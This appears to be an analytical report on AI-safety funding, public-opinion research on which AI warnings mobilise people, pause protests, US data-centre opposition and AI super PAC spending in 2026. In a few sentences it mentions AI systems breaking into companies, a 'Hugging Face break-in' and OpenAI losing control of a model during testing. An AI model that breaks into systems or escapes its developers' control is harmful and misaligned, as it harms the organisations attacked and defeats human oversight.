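Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, according to Lazzaro. That is about 50% more than Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety the following year. The comparison is rough because the companies lobbied on taxes, competition law and many other subjects, and most of the safety money was not spent on lobbying.

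By 2024, IBM, Meta, Nvidia, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the billionaire Charles Koch were supporting a campaign against strict rules, according to Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*. Congressman Ted Lieu, who had signed a warning about extinction in 2023, told Politico that fear was not enough and that he needed to know exactly what harm a law would prevent. He may have changed his mind because of the lobbying or because he had thought about how to write a law.

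AI companies also fund newsrooms. OpenAI and Microsoft promised American local newspapers $10 million in cash and software credits, partly to hire AI fellows, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project* (2024). Those fellows work on the newspapers' business and not on coverage of AI, so the conflict of interest is less direct than at Tarbell. In the 2026 elections, super PACs that wanted more regulation outspent the industry's own super PACs by $44.4 million to $27.9 million, according to Gage's *The AI factions* (2026). Much of the $44.4 million came from Anthropic and its staff.

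That makes a newer version of the charge harder to dismiss. Nine days after Jacob Coxon resigned, Crozier (2026) reported in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that Anthropic's allies were backing groups that warn about AI. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Berger says Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", but Anthropic's employees could soon be major donors to the groups that check their employer's safety claims. METR, one such group, refuses money from AI companies and their executives, while several others have published no policy on donations from AI companies' staff.

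The blogger Alexander (2026) points out in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that Dario Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Alexander also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 10% or more. This is good evidence that the fear didn't begin as marketing, but a company that sincerely holds it could still fund the groups whose proposals suit it best. Transformer expects groups that want to halt AI development, such as PauseAI and MIRI, to receive little of the Anthropic money.

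Some of the people making the charge have sponsors too. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, collected more than 10,000 posts attacking AI safety advocates and found that the attacks rose sharply just after Coxon's resignation. Accounts linked to Leading the Future, Andreessen Horowitz and the White House were among the most active, but commentators with no known link to the industry also posted heavily. Johnston advocates AI regulation. He searched for accounts that were spreading the attacks, so his method can't show how many ordinary users agreed with them.

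### How to tell paid concern from spontaneous concern

The public's main worries about AI differ from the donors', which suggests that the donors didn't create them. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism (the movement to which many of the donors belong), told Roytburg that most people fear cheating, bias and job losses, while the billionaires talk about extinction. Polls support his description of the public's fears.

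Pew's figure for concern was the same in 2026 as in 2023, although AI safety funding had grown several times over. If the funding were driving concern, the figure should have risen. Awareness of extinction risk did rise as funding grew. Donors' money may well have caused part of that increase, but AI also became far more capable in those years, and the trends alone aren't enough to separate the two causes.

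Sacrifices by unpaid people are better evidence of spontaneous concern than paid work is. Coxon gave up shares to issue his warning, and residents of Wilmington spent their evenings collecting signatures. Researchers could ask local groups for their financial records and check whether outside grants arrived before or after the first meeting.

An experiment would be better still. Tarbell could choose by lottery among newsrooms that want a fellow, and researchers could compare how the winners and losers cover AI over the following year. Funders could also award grants to local campaign groups by lottery, then compare how many people still come to meetings of the funded and unfunded groups a year after the money runs out.

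## Which messages lead people to act

In a Politico poll taken within a week of Jacob Coxon's resignation, 63% of American adults saw at least a moderate risk of advanced AI someday destroying humanity. Of those polled, 48% wanted development to pause and 31% wanted it to continue. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports these figures and argues that belief in the danger rose after the September warnings but behaviour didn't change.

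The rise from 53% to 63% may not be real, because the two surveys asked different questions. The October 2025 Yahoo News/YouGov survey, which found 53%, asked how likely AI was to destroy humanity. Politico asked how large the risk was, and 26 of its 63 points came from people who answered "moderate", some of whom may think the event unlikely. On either figure, far more people believe in the danger than act on it.

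### Why worried people stay at home

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why people who share an interest often fail to act on it. A law that makes AI safer protects everyone, including those who did nothing to get it passed. Each person can therefore leave the work to others, which economists call the free-rider problem.

Suppose a law would cut a woman's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe by one percentage point, and that this is worth $100,000 to her. If her joining the campaign raises the law's chance of passing by one in a million, joining is worth:

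$100,000 × 1/1,000,000 = $0.10

An evening is worth more than 10 cents to her, so a purely selfish person would skip the meeting and stay home even though her own life was at stake. The numbers are invented, but even if the benefit and her influence were each ten times larger, the total would be only $10.

The result changes completely if she cares even slightly about other people. Suppose she values the same benefit to each of 300 million other Americans at a thousandth of its value to her. Joining is then worth:

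300,000,000 × 0.001 × $0.10 = $30,000

A little altruism can therefore justify a lot of campaigning, provided that she believes her effort makes some difference.

Olson thought that large groups organise mainly when members get something outsiders don't, such as a trade union's insurance, or when someone can force people to join. Small groups organise more easily because each member has a bigger stake and more influence over the result. This applies to a handful of AI companies lobbying against a rule and, to a lesser degree, to the residents of a small town, where one person can collect a useful share of the signatures a ballot measure needs.

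Olson's theory doesn't easily explain why millions of people vote, march and donate with no prospect of a personal return. *Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action* (Martijn van Zomeren, Tom Postmes and Russell Spears, 2008) combined 182 results from earlier studies to find out who takes part. People were more likely to act if they thought their group was suffering an injustice, if they identified with the group, and if they believed that acting together could succeed.

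Each of these three factors had a correlation of roughly 0.35 with collective action. Each therefore accounts for about 12% of the variation by itself (the correlation squared), so all three help to predict who will act, but none predicts it well. Anger about an injustice predicted action better than an unemotional judgement that something was unfair. Many of the studies counted support for a protest, or an intention to join one, as collective action, along with actual protesting.

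Newer research on climate change has similar findings. Flinders University's *Climate change outrage fires up protests* (2026) describes a study that links protest to outrage and a feeling of moral obligation. Someone who feels obliged to act doesn't need to expect anything in return, so the incentive to free-ride won't stop her. *Interventions that promote collective climate action* (2026) describes an experiment led by Danielle Goldwert of New York University. The most effective message gave examples of past campaigns that had influenced policy, showed the energy of climate marches and asked people to recall or imagine making friends through climate action. It offered people both a chance of winning and a personal benefit they could get only by taking part.

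Opponents of a data centre usually have all three of the motives that van Zomeren and his colleagues found. They can blame the developer, they see their neighbours as fellow victims, and they can win a vote at the town hall. Preventing extinction is a less promising cause. Coxon named a culprit when he accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", but everyone would be a victim, so there is no obvious group to identify with. A person in Ohio may also doubt that she can influence companies in California, let alone in China.

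Devlin (2026), in *Down with AI doom*, criticises the idea that technology simply arrives and society has to adapt. She argues that this idea makes change seem inevitable when people are choosing it. A warning that superintelligence is only a few years away could have the same effect, frightening people but also convincing them that they can't stop it.

### Eighteen messages on fifteen screens

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. They used 18 messages, three each on children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

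The method was maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each participant saw 15 screens with four randomly chosen messages on each, and picked the most and the least compelling of the four. The average number of times that a participant saw any one message was:

15 × 4 / 18 = 3.3

Across the whole sample, each message appeared about 3,500 times. A simple way to score it is:

score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) / times shown

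If people picked a message as most compelling 1,200 times and as least compelling 500 times, it would score (1,200 − 500) / 3,500 = 0.2. Picking the most and least compelling messages is easier for participants than ranking 18 messages. It also avoids a common problem with ratings, where some people give everything a high mark.

Messages about jobs did best, then those about children, and those about existential risk did worst. The three messages about children did about equally well, so their success didn't depend on one well-worded message. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed modestly, mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants.

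Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, but it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, so the claim in the paper's abstract that it did worst "across all demographics" is an exaggeration. Each theme had only three messages, so one failure can lower a theme's rank. Mental health did badly largely because of a single message about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme would have scored about zero.

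MaxDiff can't show whether any of the messages work. Every screen produces one winner and one loser, so the scores average around zero however persuasive the messages are. The scores could have been the same whether all 18 messages led half the participants to sign a petition or none led anyone to sign. The method can also make a small difference look large. If everyone found a message about jobs very slightly more compelling than one about extinction, the jobs message would do better on every screen that showed both.

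Another weakness is that people are poor judges of what would move them. *Tell don't ask* (Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters, 2026) describes a randomised trial with more than 350,000 Facebook users, run with the climate protest group Extinction Rebellion. People asked beforehand had said that gentle, polite messages would motivate them, but urgent instructions combined with pictures of climate damage got the strongest response, according to a summary from the London School of Economics. Clicking on an advertisement takes little effort, but it is an action, whereas the Seismic participants only said what they found compelling.

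### The British trial

Social Change Lab's March 2026 trial came closer to measuring action. The lab recruited 3,467 British adults and tested 11 arguments about AI, on subjects including environmental damage, job losses, surveillance, biased algorithms and extinction. It published its analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favorable results.

Environmental harms scored highest on the lab's index of willingness to act, at 100. Job losses scored 58, harms to relationships 38 and extinction 14, the lowest score. The lab noted in Waging Nonviolence (2026), an online magazine about protest movements, that job losses ranked well below environmental harms even though they are what people mention most unprompted.

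Trippenbach and colleagues describe focus groups that suggest a reason. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. People who think keeping up is their own responsibility have nobody to be angry with, and anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the British trial. People were also more willing to act on harms that were already happening, and on harms to others they felt responsible for.

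However, the lab didn't assign anger at random. People who already distrusted AI companies would probably get angrier when reading about them and be more willing to sign a petition, even if the anger itself had no effect. Goldwert's best climate message didn't depend on anger, so it doesn't follow that campaigners have to enrage people.

The index gives little idea of how much the arguments differed in practice. A score of 14 against 100 needn't mean that the extinction argument would lead one-seventh as many people to act. Over a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end, which is impressive, but this figure includes everyone. It can't show how many would have signed anyway, or whether those who read about extinction signed less often. If the lab divided participants evenly among the 11 arguments, each group had about 315 people. With roughly 26% signing,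 the rates for two arguments would have to differ by about 7 points to stand out from chance:

1.96 × √(2 × 0.26 × 0.74 / 315) = 0.07

Messages about jobs did better than messages about extinction in both the British and American studies, and this is the main comparison the two share. Environmental harms came first in Social Change Lab's test and jobs came first in Seismic's, but that may be because the tests covered different messages. Seismic didn't test a message about the environment, and Social Change Lab didn't test one about children and chatbots.

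An online experiment by the economist Abel Brodeur and others provides some separate evidence that environmental messages are effective. Negative messages about AI's energy use increased support for regulation and reduced support for government subsidies. The effects were similar whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the messages.

### Saying yes and signing

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) compared people's intentions with their actions. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024, and almost 43% said they would sign a petition about AI and automation. The survey ended with a link to the petition on Change.org, but only about 3% of the sample signed it. So at most about one in 14 of those who said they would sign did so.

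This is far below the British trial's rate of over a quarter. The petitions differed, and people had heard much more about AI by 2026. Effort may also have mattered, because Battiston and colleagues required people to leave the survey and sign publicly on another site.

The study also included an experiment in which some participants read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by a fictitious politician about the economic effects of AI and automation, while a control group read nothing. The optimistic statement promised new jobs and higher productivity, the pessimistic one warned of job losses and worse working conditions, and the balanced one combined the two.

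The pessimistic statement increased the share of people who wanted the government to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, and the balanced one increased it by 4 points. But the balanced and optimistic statements reduced people's willingness to sign a petition by about 3 points. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI changes which policies people want but makes them less likely to mobilise. A warning about jobs can therefore persuade people without leading them to act, so Seismic's ranking of jobs as the most mobilising theme should be tested against real behaviour.

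Of the people who did sign, 52% chose a balanced petition over an optimistic or a pessimistic one. The balanced petition asked for policies to promote AI as well as to protect workers. The signers were not especially hostile to AI, so campaigners who want a complete halt might have trouble recruiting them.

### Do extinction stories distract people?

Some critics think talk of extinction does harm by drawing attention away from existing problems. According to SmarterArticles, Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told the Guardian that Terminator scenarios were a large distraction from real issues. If she is right, campaigners have a reason to avoid talking about extinction even if it would win them supporters.

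*Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) reports experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, who read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its present harms or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe, but not less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants remained more worried about the present harms than about catastrophe.

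This is good evidence that worrying about one risk doesn't make readers worry less about another, at least right after they read a headline. But newspapers have limited space and parliamentary committees hold a limited number of hearings, so extinction could still displace other subjects there, and a survey of readers wouldn't detect it. Hoes and Gilardi measured concern, not action, so their results don't show that extinction stories lead anyone to act.

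### Should campaigners lead with extinction?

Trippenbach and colleagues think people whose main worry is extinction should begin by talking about other issues. They assume industry lobbying will keep AI rules weak unless large numbers of people demand stronger ones. They argue that warnings about extinction don't mobilize that many people, but warnings about jobs and children might. Once people are engaged, campaigners can direct their demands towards general rules, such as safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability, which would also make a catastrophe less likely.

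The premise about lobbying is plausible, since ControlAI's supporters in Parliament couldn't get the British government to back a ban on superintelligence. But public pressure might not have persuaded the government either.

Trippenbach and colleagues support the claim that extinction warnings don't mobilise people with their message test and three psychological reasons: people push away reminders of their own death, find it hard to relate to a danger that resembles nothing in their own lives, and underestimate exponential growth. For example, if an AI can do tasks that take a person one hour, and that length doubles every four months, it will handle 512-hour tasks in three years. Someone who expects the length to grow by one hour every four months would guess 10 hours.

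Trippenbach and colleagues concede that they have no direct evidence that these mechanisms affect how people respond to warnings about AI. Fear of death doesn't always stop people from acting, since hundreds of thousands marched against nuclear weapons in 1982. They answer that nuclear war was easier to imagine, because the world had seen Hiroshima and many people had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. The distinction is reasonable, but it means the problem is partly a lack of examples, and future events can provide them.

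The Seismic and Social Change Lab tests both came before the Hugging Face break-in, which gave people an example of AI risk by the summer of 2026. Engagious found that the break-in could make the danger of catastrophe convincing to conservatives as well as liberals. The earlier results are therefore weak evidence of how people would respond now, though messages about extinction might still rank last if someone repeated the tests.

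Both tests also compare average responses, but campaigns depend on a few unusually committed people. Suppose 10,000 people read a message about jobs, and 1,000 sign a petition but only five become regular volunteers. Another 10,000 read about extinction, and 200 sign but 20 become regular volunteers. In this invented example, the jobs message is better for collecting signatures and the extinction message is better for recruiting volunteers. Counting signatures on a single petition would not reveal the difference in volunteering. The Harvard talk raised newcomers' estimates of the risk, but nobody checked whether they later gave any time or money to reducing it.

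The weakest step in the argument is the one from nearer harms to rules that would prevent a catastrophe. The table shows how each message did in the two tests and what people who responded to it would probably demand.

| Subject | Seismic (United States) | Social Change Lab (Britain) | Likely demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Not tested | 100 | Limits on data centres' use of power and water |
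| Jobs | First of six | 58 | Retraining, higher benefits, taxes on automation |
| Children | Second of six | Not tested separately | Age limits, safety tests, legal liability |
| Extinction | Last of six | 14 | A pause or ban, and international agreements |

Demands about jobs, such as retraining and robot taxes, would do almost nothing to stop an AI from escaping human control, because companies could still build superintelligence as fast as before. Limits on data centres might slow development if many places adopted them, but if only a few did, developers could build elsewhere. Demands for children's safety overlap most usefully with efforts to keep AI under human control, because a regulator that can require tests of a chatbot's effect on teenagers might later require tests for more dangerous abilities.

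Britain offers a partial precedent. The death of 14-year-old Molly Russell, who had seen a lot of self-harm material online, helped build support for the Online Safety Act of 2023. The law covers far more than self-harm, and the government has since moved to apply it to AI chatbots. But it deals with what users see and do online, so a company could obey it and still lose control of a model during testing, as OpenAI did in July 2026.

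Trippenbach and colleagues accept that the wider benefits aren't guaranteed. Lawmakers might stop at parental controls or warning labels, which could satisfy the public without giving any regulator new powers. The industry might also portray the campaign as a moral panic. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that campaigners can prevent this by presenting each harm as a sign that AI needs general rules. That would require supporters who joined over one problem to keep campaigning after the government deals with it.

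### The reply from those who lead with extinction

People who lead with extinction usually do so because they think the risk is real and matters more than everything else. In *A case for courage*, Nate Soares urges people who fear superintelligence to say so plainly, because those who choose a more cautious message can misjudge their audience. His dinner with an elected official and ControlAI's success in Westminster support his advice, but those politicians were talking face to face with people who could answer their questions. A member of the public who sees one sentence in an advertisement may react differently.

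A campaigner who sincerely worries about both jobs and extinction can honestly begin with either. But it would be deceptive to recruit people over jobs and then use their names to support a ban on superintelligence without their knowledge. This would be wrong, and it could ruin a campaign once supporters or journalists found out. The industry's allies already accuse safety groups of having a hidden agenda.

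A better argument for leading with extinction is that only the risk of extinction could justify some policies. A worldwide ban on superintelligence would be expensive and hard to enforce, and would mean giving up benefits that many people want. Few people would accept that to protect office jobs when wage insurance would be cheaper. Campaigners who want a ban therefore can't expect the public to support it if they don't mention extinction. Those who want safety tests or incident reports can leave it out, because several other harms justify those rules.

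Some people who are angry about AI's present effects think the extinction argument is false, or that it helps companies advertise how powerful their products are. Leading with extinction can put them off, and a movement that spoke only about extinction would lose them.

Some campaigners now combine the messages. In August 2026 the petition site WeMove Europe asked the European Union, in *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!*, to work towards a temporary pause on the most powerful AI systems. The petition mentions AI systems that had broken into companies, billionaires who profit while others live with the consequences, threats to people's livelihoods, and AI workers who wanted governments to slow the race. Everyone who signs is asking for the pause, whatever their reason. But the petition also asks for data protection, transparency and legal liability. If the European Union granted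 only those, the number of signatures wouldn't show how many people would keep campaigning for the pause.

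## Protests, local campaigns and votes

Signing a petition is one of the easiest things a worried person can do. Actions that take more effort usually attract fewer people, but they are better evidence of how much those people care. The table lists some of what people in Britain and the United States did about AI in 2026, roughly in order of how much time it took.

| What people did | What it cost them | How many |
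|---|---|---|
| Signed up to PauseAI's campaign in September | A few minutes | Tens of thousands |
| Signed a petition for a vote on data centre finance in Clarksville, Arkansas | A few minutes | 425 signatures |
| Marched in London for a pause in AI development on 21 November | An afternoon | About 1,000 people |
| Travelled from north Devon to another London march on 5 December | A whole day | 35 people |
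| Ran local groups against data centres | Months of evenings | 833 groups by the end of March |

The last row looks out of place because these acts had different aims. If each of the 833 groups had only ten active members, more than 8,000 Americans were spending their evenings fighting data centres, about eight times as many as spent one afternoon at the largest march against extinction risk.

### Marches for a pause

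PauseAI wants governments to agree to pause development of the most powerful AI systems until someone knows how to make them safe. Its first British protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023, had two participants, according to Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*. A protest in the summer of 2025 attracted a few dozen, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. On 28 February 2026, more than 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta. PauseAI (2026) called this the largest AI-focused protest ever. Its partner Pull the Plug, a new group that campaigns against AI's present harms, counted 500 people over the whole day, including a discussion afterwards.

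That record lasted less than nine months. On 21 November about 1,000 people, most of them young, marched to Downing Street to demand a pause, according to *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, an article in the Caracas newspaper Ciudad CCS. Mills (2026) gives the same figure in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* and adds that PauseAI called it the group's largest rally so far. Neither outlet says who counted the crowd, so the number may come from the organisers.

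American marches for a pause have been smaller. Nearly 200 people walked between the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in March, according to Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026). Torrez (2026) reported in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* that only about two dozen people turned up outside a technology conference in the same city on 17 September, nine days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic.

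Coxon's warning had a much larger effect on membership. Foot reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI's campaign within days. If at least 20,000 did, then at most one in 20 of them joined the November march, which drew 1,000 people. The real share was probably lower, because some marchers must have signed up earlier. Many of the new supporters may also have lived too far from London to attend.

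*One year of PauseAI UK* argues that protests can grow into a mass movement, because attendance has doubled about every seven months. In one hopeful scenario, a million people eventually march in Westminster and the prime minister agrees to open talks on a global pause. The November march was ahead of this trend. Starting from 300 people in February, doubling every seven months would have given:

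300 × 2^(8.8 / 7) ≈ 720

But at that rate, a crowd of 1,000 would take until late 2032 to double ten times and reach a million. A reader of the post raised the same problem by extending the trend to February 2029, when some forecasters expect AI to surpass the best human experts. The formula gives a crowd of about 10,600 by then. That would be a respectable march, but hundreds of thousands marched against nuclear weapons in 1982 and did not get a freeze.

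The trend is also based on a handful of events, and the organisers' funding is uncertain. PauseAI's British branch costs about £100,000 a year to run, and when the post came out it had only enough money to last until the end of June 2026. Small protests can still be useful if they get into the news or make moderate campaigners look reasonable by comparison. So far, though, very few people have protested because they fear extinction.

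### Why data centres mobilised more people

Opposition to data centres grew much faster. The research firm Data Center Watch initially counted 142 activist groups in 24 states (*$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*). Fortune (2026) reported 396 groups by the end of 2025 and 833 across 49 states three months later.

In the first quarter of 2026, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 data center projects worth about $130 billion, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (2026) puts the total for all of 2025 at $156 billion. These sums include many projects that may still go ahead. In Data Center Watch's earlier report, which covered two years, opponents had blocked $18 billion in projects and delayed another $46 billion. If the proportions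 were the same in early 2026, opponents blocked only about $37 billion of the $130 billion.

Residents can see or expect a cost to themselves. In surveys for the research service Heatmap Pro, the share of Americans who blamed data centres for rising electricity costs rose from 28% to 53% in nine months, according to TechSpot's *71% of Americans now oppose data centers near their homes*. Opinion also seems to be more negative near disputed projects. Climate Power (2026), an environmental campaign group, found that 39% of US voters viewed data centres favourably and 35% unfavourably. Among rural voters in counties with a disputed project, the figures were 34% and 46%. The disputes may have turned these voters against data centres, or disputes may be more likely where people already disliked them.

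Opponents of a data centre also know who can stop it. In July 2026 the city council of Clarksville, Arkansas, authorised up to $50 billion in bonds for equipment at one data centre and up to $5 billion for land. Residents handed in 425 signatures against each decision, which put both on the ballot for 1 December (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*). Seventeen volunteers collecting 25 signatures each could have gathered enough for one petition. The votes concerned only the financing, so a defeat for the council would not by itself have stopped construction.

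Someone who fears superintelligence has nobody comparable to petition. The February marchers asked the heads of AI companies to publicly support a pause, as a first step towards binding international rules. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already supported one in principle, but neither he nor the British prime minister could make rival companies or foreign governments agree.

Local campaigners also had good reason to think they could win, and each victory gave other towns an example to copy. Data Center Watch thinks that communities have learned an "opposition playbook". In Granovetter's threshold model, people join a collective action once enough others have, so a resident who wouldn't have been the first in the country to fight a data centre may do so after hundreds of others have.

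### How opinion turned

The share of Americans who oppose a data centre in their area rose in two separate series of polls, and Gallup found similarly high opposition in March 2026.

| Date | Heatmap Pro | Change Research | Gallup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | | 26% | |
| August 2025 | 42% | | |
| December 2025 | | 52% | |
| February 2026 | 51% | | |
| March 2026 | | | 71% |
| April 2026 | | 65% | |
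| May 2026 | 71% | | |
| August 2026 | 75% | | |

The Heatmap Pro figures come from TechSpot and, for August 2026, TechRadar. The others come from the polling firm Change Research (2026) and the Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026).

Heatmap Pro found that opposition rose fastest in the spring of 2026. It rose by 9 points in the six months to February, 20 points in the next three months, and only 4 points in the three months after that. The timing matches a turn in national opinion that several pollsters found in February and March. Local opinion had begun to move much earlier, with opposition doubling between March and December 2025 in Change Research's polls, so the change seems to have been under way before it sped up in spring 2026.

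The number of opposition groups more than doubled between January and March 2026, a period that only partly overlaps with the sharp change in Heatmap Pro's polls. New groups may have persuaded their neighbours, or people who were already angry may have formed the groups. Both probably happened, and quarterly national figures can't show which mattered more. To find out, researchers would need to poll the same towns before and after a group formed.

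Opposition to data centres also crossed party lines. In August, opponents outnumbered supporters by 43 percentage points among Republicans and by 65 among independents, according to TechRadar. Common Dreams reported that 61% of all respondents were strongly opposed. Such broad and strong opposition makes data centres a more promising issue for campaigners than most questions about AI, on which many people have weak opinions or none.

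### Is this engagement with AI risk?

The best evidence that opposition to data centres is separate from fear of AI comes from surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center. Opposition to a local data centre rose by 12 points after March 2026, while Americans' expectations of how AI would affect the country and their views on regulating it hardly changed. If growing fear of AI had caused the rise, those answers should have changed too.

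In April, Change Research asked voters about data centres, mentioning AI to some and not to others. Nationally, 55% opposed building them when the question mentioned AI, and 51% when it didn't. For local data centres, the wording made almost no difference. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because most people had probably learned by then what the buildings were for and could think of AI even when the question left it out.

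The movement's allies mostly share the residents' concerns. Data Center Watch (2026) found that statewide and national organisations were joining local groups, but that they focused on energy, water, land use and electricity rates. Some campaigns also grew out of older disputes over pollution. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes a fight that Black environmental organisers had waged for years.

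The case for a wider coalition rests mainly on the February march in London. Maxime Fournes, the head of PauseAI's international organisation, told the marchers that they had different concerns but had all concluded that AI should slow down. Transformer's reporter found that people often brought up data centres and water. Global Action Plan, which coordinated several demonstrations against British data centres that weekend, also supported the organisers. Frieda Lurken, who helped found both Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug, thought that people worried about present harms and people worried about extinction needed to work together.

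On 5 December, local campaigners against data centres were among the hundreds of people on the March Against the Machines in London, which Pull the Plug organised with Extinction Rebellion. Socialist Worker's *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech* (2026) reports that 35 of the marchers came by coach from north Devon, where they were fighting plans for a data centre and battery site near Great Torrington. One of them, Paul, called the project "totally unregulated" and complained that nobody had genuinely consulted the town. After a severe drought, a farmer and councillor named Cheryl worried about the water it would need. A campaigner from east London told the rally that a data centre planned for Brick Lane would speed up gentrification.

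None of these three people mentioned extinction. Paul's complaint about regulation and consultation does fit Pull the Plug's demand for democratic control of AI, so the Devon group had taken up at least one demand beyond its own site. But 35 people is a small number even locally, since Paul said hundreds had attended public meetings in the town. A socialist newspaper may also have preferred to quote people who blamed billionaires.

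The organisers also recruited people by raising concerns other than extinction. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* lists misinformation, surveillance, stolen copyright, environmental damage and the spread of data centres. Mills reports that some marchers carried placards reading "Stop AI before it stops us", but that slogan could express fear of losing a job as well as fear of extinction.

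On this evidence, most opposition to data centres is about harms nearer than extinction. People who fear extinction have found allies among the opponents, but there are few signs that they have converted those allies to their view. A more systematic test would be to collect the published demands of the 833 American groups and check what share ask for anything beyond limits on data centres, such as safety tests for AI models, and whether that share is growing.

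Local opposition to data centres could affect AI risk even if the opponents don't fear it, because companies need data centres to train more powerful systems. According to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026), Goldman Sachs warned investors after the November elections that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of the data centre capacity planned in the United States. That would hinder AI development more than anything PauseAI has achieved, though the effect might be temporary and companies could build in other countries. Residents who oppose a data centre because of its water use would also have no reason to object if the developer switched to dry cooling or moved the site 500 miles away.

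### The local votes of November 2026

On 3 November, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres, according to a CNBC report quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost 40 of them (Stanciuc, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, 2026). McCauley counted 46 losses in 47 votes for the year to 13 November, so the industry also lost the other six.

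Other totals are lower because they count different things. Hashim writes that over 30 restrictive measures "passed". A count of measures that passed leaves out places where opponents won by voting no, such as Wilmington, Ohio, where the vote was on whether to keep the council's decision.

The measures also varied in what they could achieve, so 40 victories don't mean that voters stopped 40 data centres. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) includes bans, limits on electricity use, votes on zoning and on agreements with developers, and advisory questions. An advisory vote shows a council what residents want but doesn't oblige it to act.

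A measure usually reaches the ballot because somebody objects to a project, and a town that welcomes its data centre has little reason to hold a vote. The results therefore also don't show that 98% of American towns would vote the same way. The polls suggest that opponents would still win in most places, since 65% to 75% of Americans opposed a data centre in their own area by the spring and summer of 2026.

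Reporters attributed the results mostly to local concerns. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, mentions electricity costs, local control and the rapid growth of AI infrastructure, while Mahoney stresses utility costs and pollution. The local measures are still the clearest evidence available on whether Americans will vote against the AI industry, because they concerned only data centres, whereas a vote for Congress combines dozens of issues.

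### What the super PACs spent

The AI industry copied its election strategy from Fairshake, a super PAC that cryptocurrency companies used in 2024. The strategy is to raise a very large sum, spend heavily against a few opponents, and support friendly candidates in both parties. If it works, lawmakers who are never attacked will still avoid offending the industry, because they have seen what happened to those who were.

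Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards, has had significant support from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Public First's donors include Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million.

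Published totals for the midterms range from about $50 million to $250 million. Most of the difference comes from whose money each total includes and which part of the campaign it covers.

| Total | Whose spending | Which elections | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250 million | Cryptocurrency and AI super PACs together | Whole election cycle | White |
| $79 million | AI super PACs on both sides | 68 House and Senate seats, whole cycle | Stan |
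| $72.3 million | Super PACs for and against more AI regulation | 2026 elections | Gage |
| $50.7 million | Leading the Future and Public First | Primaries only | Sledge |
| Over $50 million | Leading the Future and Public First | Nearly 50 races | Curi |

The first two totals agree after subtracting the cryptocurrency money. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) puts the cryptocurrency share at $170 million, which leaves $80 million for AI. Gage's total combines both sides' spending and may be lower than Stan's because it leaves out smaller groups or the last days of spending. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) gives only a minimum, so its figure is compatible with the others.

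The industry's share of Gage's total is $27.9 million, which is surprisingly small for a network that started with about $100 million and finished with just over $20 million. Totals for House and Senate races leave out staff, state elections and general advertising, which may account for much of the difference.

The two networks spent $21.3 million, or 42% of their spending in primaries, for or against Alex Bores in the primary for New York's 12th District, according to Sledge. Stan's figures are slightly higher, at over $8.1 million from Leading the Future against Bores and about $15 million from Public First for him. The industry kept Bores, who had co-written New York's AI safety law, out of Congress, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

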